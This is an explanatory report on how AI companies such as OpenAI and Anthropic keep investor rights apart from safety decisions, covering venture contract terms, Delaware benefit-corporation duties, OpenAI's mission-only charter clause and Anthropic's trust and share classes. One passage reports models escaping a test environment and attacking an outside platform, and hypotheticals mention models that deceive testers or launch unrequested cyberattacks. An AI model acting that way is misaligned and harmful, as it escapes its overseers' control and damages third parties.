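# Keeping investor rights apart from safety, security and mission commitments in AI companies

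## What rights do investors get, and which of them can reach safety decisions?

In company law, ring-fencing means separating one set of decisions or assets from the people who hold rights over another. Several AI developers use it to back a promise that their investors will not decide questions of safety, security or mission. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have the most elaborate arrangements. Both sell stock to private investors, and those who put in billions of dollars expect rights in return. Some of these rights concern only money, but others can affect, often indirectly, whether a company delays a model or reports an accident.

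Most contracts between AI companies and their investors are private, but the American venture capital industry publishes model contracts. These show what investors customarily ask for, though not what any particular AI company signed. Any suggestion here that a clause could influence a safety decision is based on the clause's wording, not on any record of what investors have done.

### Who runs a Delaware company

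The for-profit companies of OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Stockholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the chief executive, and executives make the daily decisions. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, some major transactions need approval from both the board and the stockholders, but the board generally makes business decisions. An investor who owns 10% of the stock therefore gets no vote on whether a model is ready for release.

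In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who use this power owe the corporation and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care means informing themselves before they decide. Loyalty means putting the company's interest ahead of their own and any outside sponsor's, so a director picked by an investor still owes loyalty to the company and all its stockholders. Courts defer to directors who meet both standards, so a board that delays a risky model because an accident would ruin the business should face little legal risk. A delay that benefits the public but only hurts stockholders is harder to defend.

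In an Associated Press report on the Boston 25 News website, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated that case with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, in Gadinis's view they would have breached their fiduciary duties by refusing his offer, because it so far exceeded their advisers' valuation. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is meant to give directors more freedom in such cases. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a stated public benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic are both PBCs.

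The duty to balance interests gives a board a lot of discretion. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements give the company wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. There is also little experience to draw on, because the PBCs already on the stock market, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than either AI company.

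### The three commitments

A mission commitment is a promise to pursue a stated purpose even when that costs money. Anthropic pledges in its regulatory filings, the Associated Press reported, to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. For an AI developer, the promise covers decisions to delay, restrict or withdraw a model it judges unsafe. Those decisions can conflict with an investor's interests, because a model earns nothing while it is withheld.

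A security commitment is a promise to protect the company's systems from theft and misuse. The most important things to protect are a model's weights, the numbers that are learned in training and needed to run the model. Investors can weaken security by objecting to its cost. They can also leak technical information they receive if they guard it badly or own part of a rival.

An incident-reporting commitment is a promise to tell authorities, affected people or the public when a model causes harm, escapes its controls or is obtained by unauthorized people. Bad news lowers the value of a company's stock, so an investor has a motive to learn of an incident early and to delay its disclosure to everyone else.

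### The papers of a financing round

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture capital, offers free forms for a financing round, called the *Model Legal Documents*. Its page for them describes each form as a starting point that the parties should tailor. Square brackets mark wording that the parties can keep or strike, even in the forms' titles. The NVCA announced the current versions in October 2025.

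Five main documents set out investors' rights. The certificate of incorporation, or charter, sets the powers of each class of stock. The stock purchase agreement sets the price and conditions of the sale. The investors' rights agreement covers information, future stock purchases and promises by the company, while the voting agreement determines who sits on the board. The fifth document restricts the resale of shares. According to *NVCA Forms*, by the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, the charter is the only one that companies file with a government agency. Outsiders can therefore look up a veto in the charter, but not an observer seat granted in a private contract.

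Investors in such a round usually buy preferred stock. It has privileges that the common stock held by founders and employees lacks, and it can be converted into common stock.

### Economic and voting rights

Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet* sorts the charter's terms into economic rights and control rights. The economic rights include dividends and the liquidation preference, which is the right to be paid before common stockholders if the company closes or is sold. Anti-dilution terms let preferred stock convert into common stock at a better rate if the company later sells stock at a lower price. Some investors also get redemption rights, which let them make the company buy back their shares.

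None of these rights gives an investor a say in decisions about a model, but they can still make caution more expensive. If a company withholds its main product for six months and then has to sell stock at a lower price, anti-dilution terms shift part of the loss from the investors to the founders and employees, who decide whether to withhold it. Redemption could be worse, because a large investor might demand cash just when a delay has cut revenue.

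Voting rights work through the board. In the example in NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Voting Agreement* (2025), preferred stockholders elect one director, common stockholders elect two, and all of them together elect the rest. Everyone who signs also agrees to vote for the person a named investor designates. That director owes loyalty to the company, but the signers must vote them out if the investor asks in writing.

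An investors' director with one vote on a board of seven can decide little alone, but could also influence safety decisions through a committee. In 2024 NVCA added optional charter wording that requires every board committee to include any director of the preferred stockholders who wishes to join, unless the committee exists solely to consider a matter on which that director has a conflict of interest. The law firm Baker Donelson describes this wording in *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling*. An AI company that adopted it unchanged and later set up a safety committee would probably have to give the investors' director a place on it.

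### Veto rights

A protective provision is an investor's contractual or charter right to veto specified company actions. Baker Donelson's list of the usual subjects in the model charter includes mergers and sales, new stock that ranks equal to or above the investors' own, employee stock plans, debt, and some actions of subsidiaries, but not the release of AI models.

The veto over stock matters more than it seems to, because a company may decide, after investors have arrived, to create a special share that lets an independent body choose directors. NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, in the notes to an older version, describes it as unusual for a venture-backed company to let its board create new series of preferred stock alone. If the board lacks that authority, the company must ask stockholders to amend the charter, which gives investors a say over a share that would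 reduce their influence. That is a good reason to create the share before they invest.

The budget veto is the investor right closest to daily operations. According to Morrison Foerster's guide for founders, *Ask a MoFo Common Provisions in Venture Capital Term Sheets*, lead investors often insist that the board approve an annual budget and that their own designee be among those approving. The Angel Capital Association's *Angel Fundamentals* likewise describes vetoes on key matters held by the investors' director. Such a director cannot order a release, but can reject a budget that sets aside a fifth of the company's computing power for safety tests, and keep rejecting it until the share is cut to a tenth. NVCA's 2024 form defined the approved budget as one approved with the preferred directors' vote, but its October 2025 agreement requires only the board's approval.

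Whether an investor's veto is binding can depend on whether it is in the company's charter or in a private contract. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code lets a charter take powers away from the board but makes no such exception for private contracts. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Co.* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery relied on that section to strike down several of a key stockholder's rights to approve company actions in advance. In another case, a Delaware court rejected a founder's contractual right to approve any significant decision about senior officers. At an AI company, such a right would cover decisions about the chief executive who signs off on releases. Contractual vetoes may still be valid, however, because section 122(18) gives corporations a power to make contracts with stockholders "notwithstanding" section 141(a).

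NVCA responded to *Moelis* by making several of the company's promises to investors subject to the directors' fiduciary duties. Under such wording, a director's duty prevails over the investor's contract, so it matters a lot whether that duty is to stockholders alone or also to a public benefit.

### Information rights

An information right is an investor's right to receive or inspect company information. NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025) grants it to "major" investors, whose shareholding is above a threshold the parties choose. They receive annual, quarterly and sometimes monthly accounts, and the approved budget. They may also visit the premises, examine the books and question officers, though the company can withhold trade secrets and confidential information.

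A board observer can learn much more about a model's behaviour than an investor can learn from the company's accounts. The observer attends every board meeting without a vote and receives the same papers as directors. The company may exclude the observer to protect legal privilege, trade secrets or highly confidential information, to avoid competitive harm, or because of a conflict of interest. Safety incidents are not a listed ground for exclusion. A theft of model weights would probably count as highly confidential, but it is less clear that the company could exclude the observer while directors discuss a model that deceived its testers.

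The model agreement forbids the investor that employs the observer from disclosing such news, with exceptions for advisers, partners and others. It allows the investor to use confidential information only to monitor the investment and make decisions about it. Declining to join the next financing round is one such decision, so the investor can hear of an incident before any regulator does and act on it without breaking the contract.

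The form keeps information from competitors, but a financial firm does not count as a competitor if it owns less than 20% of each rival and cannot appoint directors there. So a fund that owns 15% of one AI developer could receive another's confidential accounts. NVCA advises more caution with strategic investors, which are companies with their own business interest in the company they fund.

The same agreement also has optional clauses limiting the rights of foreign investors, whose involvement can bring in the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the federal body that reviews such deals for national security risks. A foreign investor receives no significant non-public technical information. Unless the board approves, it also gets no board or observer seat, no more than 10% of the votes, and no part in substantive decisions about the use, development or release of critical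 technology. Lawyers could draft similar limits for every investor in an AI company. Investors' contracts sometimes help security directly, as with an optional clause that commits the company to restrict access to sensitive data, assess its risks and train its staff.

### Exit rights

Exit rights let investors turn stock into cash. Under the model agreement, holders of a majority of the investors' registrable shares can demand that the company file for a public offering, typically starting three to five years after the deal. A drag-along clause requires the other stockholders to join a sale once specified groups approve it. NVCA says the clause is usually meant to stop small holders from obstructing a sale, not to let investors force one alone, and the form includes an option to require separate approval by the board and the founders.

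A sale can end a safety arrangement, because the buyer will usually replace the board. Nixon Peabody's *NVCA Investor Rights Agreement* notes that a stock market listing typically ends these contractual rights. Investors then lose their observer seats, their access to private accounts and the security clause. Public stockholders, who can vote and sell their shares, replace a few investors with privileged access.

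### An invented example

Suppose an investment fund pays $10 billion for 10% of an AI company, valuing the company at $100 billion, and the fund's lawyers send a list of requests. A request is harmless if the company could still make any safety decision without the fund's consent, without a contractual penalty, and without giving the fund sensitive information. It is risky if its effect depends on its wording. It is incompatible if the fund could block or punish a safety decision.

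| The fund asks for | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its $10 billion back first in a sale | Harmless | In a sale at $40 billion the fund takes $10 billion instead of $4 billion, with no say over models |
| The right to buy 10% of the next stock issue | Harmless | In a $30 billion round the fund may buy $3 billion of stock |
| Quarterly accounts | Harmless | They show spending in total, not test results |
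| A veto over stock that ranks above its own | Risky | It could block a special share for an independent body, unless the contract exempts one |
| One of seven board seats | Risky | The director cannot win a vote alone but may join a safety committee |
| A board observer | Risky | The observer hears of incidents unless the company can close that part of the meeting |
| Its director's approval of the budget | Risky | It reaches safety and security spending unless the contract excludes both |
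| $4 billion of the price held back until the next model is on sale | Incompatible | Every delay on safety grounds postpones $4 billion |
| Consent to hiring or dismissing the chief executive | Incompatible | The fund could protect an executive who ignores the safety rules, or block the successor |
| Consent before the company reports an incident | Incompatible | The fund could hold up a warning |
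| The right to force a sale alone after five years | Incompatible | A buyer could replace the directors and drop the rules |

Reasonable lawyers would classify some of these rights differently. A budget veto that doesn't exclude safety spending belongs with the incompatible requests, and a board seat is nearly harmless if its holder must leave the room for safety matters.

### Bargaining power

Suppose the company grants only the harmless requests. A year later it needs $30 billion for data centres, and the fund has indicated it will provide $12 billion, far more than the $3 billion it has a right to invest. The company's newest model then fails a safety test. The fund's partners remark that they would struggle to justify investing in a company with nothing new to sell. They have exercised no right, and the board is still legally free to hold the model back, but every director knows that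 doing so might lose the company the fund's $12 billion.

Investors have legal rights, which a court can enforce, and bargaining power, which comes from being able to walk away and doesn't depend on the charter. Each can strengthen the other. NVCA notes in its model that companies often allocate new stock by negotiation, with investors waiving their right to an exact share, yet investors regard the right as a key term because it strengthens their position in later financings. Investors can also write their bargaining power into a contract by paying in instalments. The October 2025 NVCA forms include terms for such deals, and *Milestone Money NVCA Standardizes Tranched Financings*, an article on Mondaq, warns founders about vague milestones and payments that depend on an investor's discretion. A supplier-investor, a company that both owns part of an AI developer and sells it chips, cloud capacity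 or finance, has further bargaining power because it controls those supplies.

Better drafting cannot remove this kind of pressure. Cash reserves, customer revenue and a choice of funders would reduce it, but a company that spends money quickly may have none of them.

### Where a company can build the separation

Two of the four places to put legal limits are the directors' duties and the election of the board. A charter can set whose interests count when the board decides on safety, and OpenAI's requires directors to consider only the mission on such questions. At Anthropic, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects some of the directors, so investors do not choose them all.

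A company can also give power over releases to people whom investors do not appoint. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's for-profit company, has a Safety and Security Committee that can require safeguards or halt a release. This power is useful when a board is divided or slow, but only if the committee learns of the danger in time.

Finally, a company can use its investor contracts to deny investors a veto, close part of a board meeting to observers or exempt safety spending from investors' approval of the budget. These contracts are the hardest for outsiders to check because companies do not have to file them with the charter.

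## Can a charter make directors put safety ahead of shareholders' money?

A Delaware company's charter can change what directors must consider when they decide whether to release a model. Directors of an ordinary corporation act for its stockholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) balance stockholders' money against other interests, unless the charter sets a stricter rule. OpenAI PBC's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. A board can usually postpone a dangerous model under any of these three rules, which differ mainly in whether money can count as a reason to release it.

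### Ordinary corporations

Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must put stockholders first and may not put other goals ahead of profit, but that managers can get away with sacrificing some profit for the public's sake if the sacrifice is modest, subtle or occasional. A few extra weeks of testing would probably be modest enough. A longer delay would need a business reason, such as what an accident would cost the company.

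### The balancing duty of a PBC

Section 362(a) of the Delaware corporation law requires a PBC to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its public benefit. At an AI developer, those people could include users, workers whose jobs a model replaces, and victims of a cyberattack that a model carries out.

According to Fried and Reiter, neither the statute nor the Delaware courts have explained how directors should balance the three interests. Directors could weigh them equally, giving profit about 33%, or they could give profit 20% and the others 40% each. The statute also sets no minimum weight for the public benefit, so a board that gave profit 80% could still claim to be balancing the interests.

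Section 365(b) makes these choices hard to challenge. Directors satisfy their duties if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the decision, and avoid a choice that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Fried and Reiter call this a very low bar, since a decision passes if even one reasonable person would approve it. OpenAI's charter exempts even directors who fail the test from damages, unless they have a conflict of interest. A PBC's directors must therefore weigh the public benefit, but the law rarely requires them to choose it.

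### OpenAI's old operating agreement

OpenAI's investors once accepted a stronger rule. From 2019 until its recapitalization in October 2025, OpenAI ran its business through a limited liability company (LLC), and Delaware lets an LLC's owners set its managers' duties by contract. OpenAI published only excerpts of this contract, its operating agreement. Under one excerpt, the company's duty to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter (a statement of principles on its website, not its corporate charter) takes precedence "over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of lawyers, campaigners and a former OpenAI employee, quoted this sentence in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware as evidence that every commercial interest ranked below the mission.

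The agreement also warned investors, in unusually blunt terms, that they could lose their capital and see no return. It said the company might never make a profit, had no obligation to make one, and could put all its cash flow back into research without owing investors anything. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. An investor who had signed this would struggle to argue in court that the company had wronged them by putting caution ahead of returns.

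The ranking mattered in November 2023, when the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, who controlled the LLC, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. According to a press account that Fried and Reiter quote, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die", and one of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. The director probably had the better legal case, because on Fried and Reiter's reading, the LLC's structure put no fiduciary limit on harming investors. A duty to the mission can protect directors from investors' lawsuits, but not from pressure by employees. The board reinstated Altman within a week, after about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave.

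### OpenAI's mission-only clause

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the LLC into a PBC. Under the default rule, the mission would have dropped from first place to one of three interests that directors had to balance. A revised plan of May 2025 kept the nonprofit in control, but Not For Private Gain argued that control alone would not keep the mission first. A director elected by the nonprofit would have the same balancing duty as one elected by investors, and could decide in a particular case that the balance favoured profit. The nonprofit could dismiss that director, but the successor would have the same duty. The group asked the attorneys general to insist on a charter clause that ranked the mission above all other interests.

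The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a narrower clause. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings made the clause a condition of not objecting to OpenAI's recapitalization. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she wanted to keep OpenAI's financial interests from diluting its public safety mission. Paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the same clause, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes nearly identical wording from Delaware's statement of no objection.

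The clause is in Article III of OpenAI PBC's charter, which Fried and Reiter reproduce. On safety and security issues, the board "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Obeying this rule fulfils the directors' fiduciary duties, and neither they nor the company's officers are liable for complying or for "facilitating compliance". The usual balancing duty applies to everything else, such as the price of a ChatGPT subscription. The old agreement put the mission above profit on every issue.

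### A $2 billion delay

Suppose an AI company has finished a model that would earn $2 billion over the next six months. Its testers then find that the model sometimes launches cyberattacks without being asked, and fixing it would take the same six months. The board estimates a 10% chance that the unrepaired model would cause an accident that does $30 billion of harm, of which the company would have to pay $5 billion. Delaying the release until the model is fixed would remove that risk but lose the $2 billion.

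The expected harm is 10% of $30 billion, or $3 billion. The company would bear $0.5 billion of this and outsiders $2.5 billion. The delay therefore costs stockholders $2 billion and saves them $0.5 billion, a net loss of $1.5 billion.

In an ordinary corporation, the directors cannot legally postpone the release just to spare outsiders $2.5 billion of harm. They can postpone it if they think an accident would also cost the company, say, $20 billion in lost customers. The expected loss to stockholders would then be 10% of $25 billion, or $2.5 billion, which is more than the delay costs. Courts usually defer to such an estimate if it is honest, so a careful board can often delay a release lawfully.

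The directors of a public benefit corporation must take into account the $2.5 billion that outsiders would lose from the release. If they weigh both groups' losses equally, they should postpone, because stockholders would lose only $1.5 billion from the delay. If they count stockholders' losses double, that $1.5 billion becomes $3 billion, which favors releasing. A court would probably accept either decision.

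Assuming this is a safety issue, OpenAI's directors must leave the stockholders' $1.5 billion out of their decision. They compare the danger with whatever good the model would do for humanity during the six months. They are not allowed to consider how a delay would affect the stock price or the shares that employees own.

| | Ordinary corporation | PBC | OpenAI PBC, on safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
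| May directors postpone? | Yes, for a reason that serves stockholders | Yes | Yes, if they think it serves the mission |
| May they release? | Yes | Yes, after weighing the harm to others | Only if they think it serves the mission |
| What must they do? | Inform themselves and act for stockholders | Inform themselves and balance three interests | Decide on the mission alone |
| What may they not weigh? | Harm to outsiders for its own sake | Their own private interests | Stockholders' returns, or any interest other than the mission |

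No law requires a board to do this arithmetic, and real estimates would be far less certain. A board that wanted to release the model could lower the 10% estimate to 5%, and an outsider would find the lower figure hard to disprove under any of the rules.

### What counts as a safety and security issue?

OpenAI's clause depends on a phrase that its published terms do not define. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the phrase includes everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do or decide in that role, and the board's decisions on the same matters. The committee can halt a release, so a release that it reviews almost certainly falls under the clause. Beyond that, the wording is circular, because the phrase is explained by what the committee decides, while the memorandum describes the committee's approval right as covering company actions "relating to safety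 and security".

Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The contract that gives the committee its approval right may define the phrase, but OpenAI has not published that contract.

Fried and Reiter expect the clause to apply broadly, because many AI projects raise some safety or security issue. On that reading, it could cover how much computing power the company uses for safety tests, or whether it accepts a military contract. On a narrow reading, it would cover little beyond the releases that the committee reviews. In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain regretted that the clause does not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company could protect its revenue by opposing a safety law.

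The published terms also don't specify who decides whether an issue falls under the clause. Presumably the board does, since it manages the company. Directors who want the $2 billion could then treat the release date as a commercial question and balance it in the usual way. The committee could take up the matter itself, because its members' decisions fall under the clause, but only if it knew about the problem.

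### The mission and the safer choice

Even when an issue is clearly about safety, the clause does not require directors to choose the safer option. The charter defines the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, including by conducting or funding AI research. It mentions safe development in a separate sentence about what the company "may also" support. A director could sincerely believe that humanity will be better off if OpenAI releases its model before a less careful rival does.

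A director could also argue that the $2 billion would pay for research and so serve the mission. The clause bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests, but it is unclear whether it also bars them from treating revenue as a means to the mission. If it doesn't, they could still make most of the financial case for a release. This may be the clause's most serious weakness, because OpenAI needs a lot of money for its research and the argument would often be sincere.

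The clause also binds the board, not the employees who make most safety decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The group rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only clause because of this and other incidents. That rating goes a bit beyond the evidence. The incident shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but not that any director weighed money against safety, or even that the board knew about the tests.

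### Does Delaware law allow the clause?

The California Attorney General's memorandum describes the clause as "consistent with Section 141(a)", the provision that lets a charter take powers away from the board. Supporters of the clause can argue that if a charter may give the board's powers to someone else, it may also limit the reasons for which the board uses them. Not For Private Gain pointed to section 102(b)(1), which permits charter provisions "limiting and regulating the powers" of directors if they do not conflict with Delaware law. The clause is also less likely to be struck down in the charter than in a private contract of the kind the court invalidated in *Moelis*.

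A stockholder challenging the clause could reply that these sections are mainly about powers. Loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders is a duty, and Delaware gives corporations less freedom than LLCs to remove it. Section 362(a) is another difficulty because it requires a PBC's directors to balance three interests, while the clause lets them consider only one.

The charter's drafters seem to have anticipated this objection. They introduced the clause with the words "having considered the appropriate balance of the factors", which suggests that the company struck the balance once, in the charter, for all later safety decisions. The stockholder would argue that directors cannot balance interests in a decision that nobody has yet faced. OpenAI could answer that a general rule is one way of balancing, and that the company still weighs stockholders' interests in the rest of its business.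 Both arguments are plausible on the statute's wording.

Fried and Reiter, writing six months after the clause took effect, cite no court ruling on it. They take it at face value and conclude that directors will often be free to ignore profit, or even obliged to.

If a court held the clause invalid, OpenAI's directors could still postpone a $2 billion release under their balancing duty. They would lose some protection from lawsuits, and the public would lose the protection of a rule that bars directors from weighing stockholders' money. The clause's validity therefore matters most when the directors want to release a model and someone else wants to stop them, but few people have the right to sue to do so.

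### Does a PBC have to do anything for the public?

Critics object that, outside OpenAI's clause, the PBC form allows directors to make public-minded decisions but doesn't require them to. A 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain, co-signed by Michael Dorff, a PBC specialist at UCLA's law school, called the duty to the public benefit "toothless in practice". Only significant shareholders can enforce it, and the letter stated that no reported case showed any of them doing so in the more than ten years the Delaware law had existed.

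OpenAI has defended the public benefit corporation (PBC) in two slightly different ways. When it announced its revised plan in May 2025, it described a PBC as a company that has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission (OpenAI, 2025). *Our structure*, a page on OpenAI's website, goes further and describes a PBC as "required to advance its stated mission". The earlier description is closer to the statute, under which a board that considers the mission and then decides that profit outweighs it has probably complied.

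A better defence is that permission alone is valuable. Directors who want to be careful need protection from stockholders who would rather have the money, and an ordinary corporation gives them little once the sacrifice is large and obvious. Fried and Reiter agree that a PBC lets managers make substantial, conspicuous and continuing sacrifices. They write mainly about the danger this freedom poses to investors, and their concern is some evidence that the freedom is real.

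Permission to put safety first helps only if directors want to use it. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably drift towards maximizing profit even if shareholders have little power. It attributes this drift to "superstakeholders", people and companies that the developer needs and has promised a large part of its future profits. AI companies depend on scarce researchers and on big technology firms' resources, so their directors have to keep these groups content. The critics are right about what the law requires, and the PBC's defenders are right that a cautious board is safer in one, but neither point settles how a board will behave when several billion dollars are at stake.

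### What Anthropic tells its new stockholders

Anthropic relies on the balancing duty alone. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, sets out that duty for investors. It also calls the governance structure "novel" and refers readers to risk factors about it. The cover does not rank the three interests or state how much profit the company might give up. OpenAI's old agreement was far more direct. It compared an investment to a donation and said that the company might never make a profit.

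Anthropic has promised one contribution that investors can measure, a pledge of at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund, according to the Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. If the company issues new stock to give the fund 5% of the total, an investor who owned 10% of Anthropic will then own 9.5%. The cost of postponing models has no such limit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. She expects competition, including from Chinese models that will answer almost any request, to put pressure on the companies' existing guardrails.

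Under the balancing duty, Anthropic's directors could respond to that pressure by postponing a $2 billion release or by going ahead with it. As Fried and Reiter note, the company's charter has no specific instructions on how to weigh the public benefit against other interests. The outcome would therefore depend mostly on who the directors are.

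## Who elects the board if investors do not?

At Anthropic, the seven founders and a trust together choose most or all of the directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit chooses every director. An investor with billions of dollars of stock in either company has no realistic way to elect a majority of its board. Both arrangements have a weak point. Press reports suggest that Anthropic's trust can fill only three of seven seats without anyone else's consent, and OpenAI's nonprofit has almost the same people on its own board as on the board it appoints.

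### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic planned early on to give outsiders a say over its board. Its 2021 Series A documents provided for a Long-Term Benefit Committee, which would elect its first director in 2023. Before then, the company had lawyers look for flaws in the plan, and the committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. In 2023, Anthropic publicly described the trust as an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others.

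The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, called Class T, which lets it elect and remove a certain number of directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers for the design, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* how that number was to grow. The board then had five seats, and the trust would elect one director at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years in any case.

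Founders usually lose some control each time a company raises money. Under this schedule, raising money could also bring the trust closer to electing a majority of the board. Anthropic also created a seat for a director elected by investors who bought stock in its 2023 Series C round or later. That director could argue the investors' case but had only one of five votes.

Anthropic said it phased the trust in slowly so that it could correct mistakes in an untested structure. It also thought a young company works best with few people to consult, but needs more checks as it grows and affects the public more.

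Class T also entitles the trust to advance notice of some actions that could significantly change the company. Anthropic calls these rights "protective provisions", a term that usually means a veto, but it describes only a right to notice. The trustees can object to a merger, for example, and perhaps replace directors who support it, but notice alone doesn't let them block it.

Legally, the LTBT is a purpose trust, which exists to achieve an aim rather than to hold property for particular people. Its aim is the same as the company's. The trustees' job is to see that the directors carry out their balancing duty responsibly. That duty does not require putting safety first, and a trustee who ignored stockholders altogether would probably be misusing the trust's power.

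Anthropic wanted the trustees to think about extreme events, and to choose directors who would give executives a reason to test new models for catastrophic risks and guard those models against foreign governments, even if a rival released its model first. It did not expect the trustees to take part in ordinary commercial decisions.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since. Each serves one year at a time. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive, but Morley and colleagues mention no duty to follow the advice. The trustees can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse, for instance, to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a plainly unreasonable expense.

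Only one of the original five trustees remains. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and a vacancy as of late October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and has served since 2023. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke joined in June 2026, and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic had also announced, is not on the list.

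Anthropic says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In 2023 they included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. Judging by Lichtenberg's descriptions, none of the current four comes from that field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, his commentary on the company's stock market filing, that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

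That may matter less than it seems, because the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and they have picked people who have run large companies, such as Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. But if the directors split over whether a model is safe, the trustees will have to decide whose judgment to trust, and most of their information will come from the company.

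### Five classes of stock

Anthropic divided its stock into five classes before it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. The cover of its October prospectus describes all five, and the main features in this table come from it. Lichtenberg adds the names of the business partners.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share | Yes |
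| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Class N stock is important for limiting the influence of Anthropic's supplier-investors. Amazon and Google can profit from the company's success, but they cannot use their Class N stock to elect its directors. The restriction generally ends on a sale, because Class N stock converts to voting Class A stock when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund also holds Class N stock, so it has no say in electing directors either. According to Lichtenberg, the fund received 846.8 million shares, or roughly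 5% of the company.

The prospectus cover does not mention a seat reserved for investors like the one created in 2023. Class A stockholders now vote with the founders' company on every seat that the trust does not fill. The Class A stockholders have 49.9% of the votes, so according to the prospectus they generally cannot change the result of a vote or an election of directors, "regardless of how they vote".

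### How one share gets 50.1% of the vote

The founders' company, Founder LLC, owns a single Class F share. This share has no fixed number of votes. Instead, Anthropic calculates the number for each stockholder vote so that it comes to 50.1% of the total. If *V* is the number of all other votes and *F* the number for Class F, then

*F* / (*F* + *V*) = 0.501, so *F* = (0.501 / 0.499) × *V*, or about 1.004 × *V*.

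If there are 10 billion other votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion, so the founders would win by about 40 million votes even if every other stockholder voted against them. If Anthropic then issued another 2 billion Class A shares to raise money, there would be 12 billion other votes and the Class F share would carry about 12.05 billion, so the founders would keep the same control without paying anything.

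No single founder controls these votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the members of Founder LLC as Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote, so any four can direct the Class F share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Some decisions require a larger majority, according to *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus by the small news site Libnanews.

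If the founders cannot reach a majority, the LLC's votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders. Say three founders support a candidate for the board, three oppose her and one abstains, while Class A stockholders favour her by 60% to 40%. With the same 10 billion other votes, the LLC would cast about 6.02 billion votes for her and 4.02 billion against, and she would win. Public shareholders would therefore have a voice if the founders deadlocked, so the Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) is nearly, but not entirely, right to claim that they will have "zero voice" in how the company is run.

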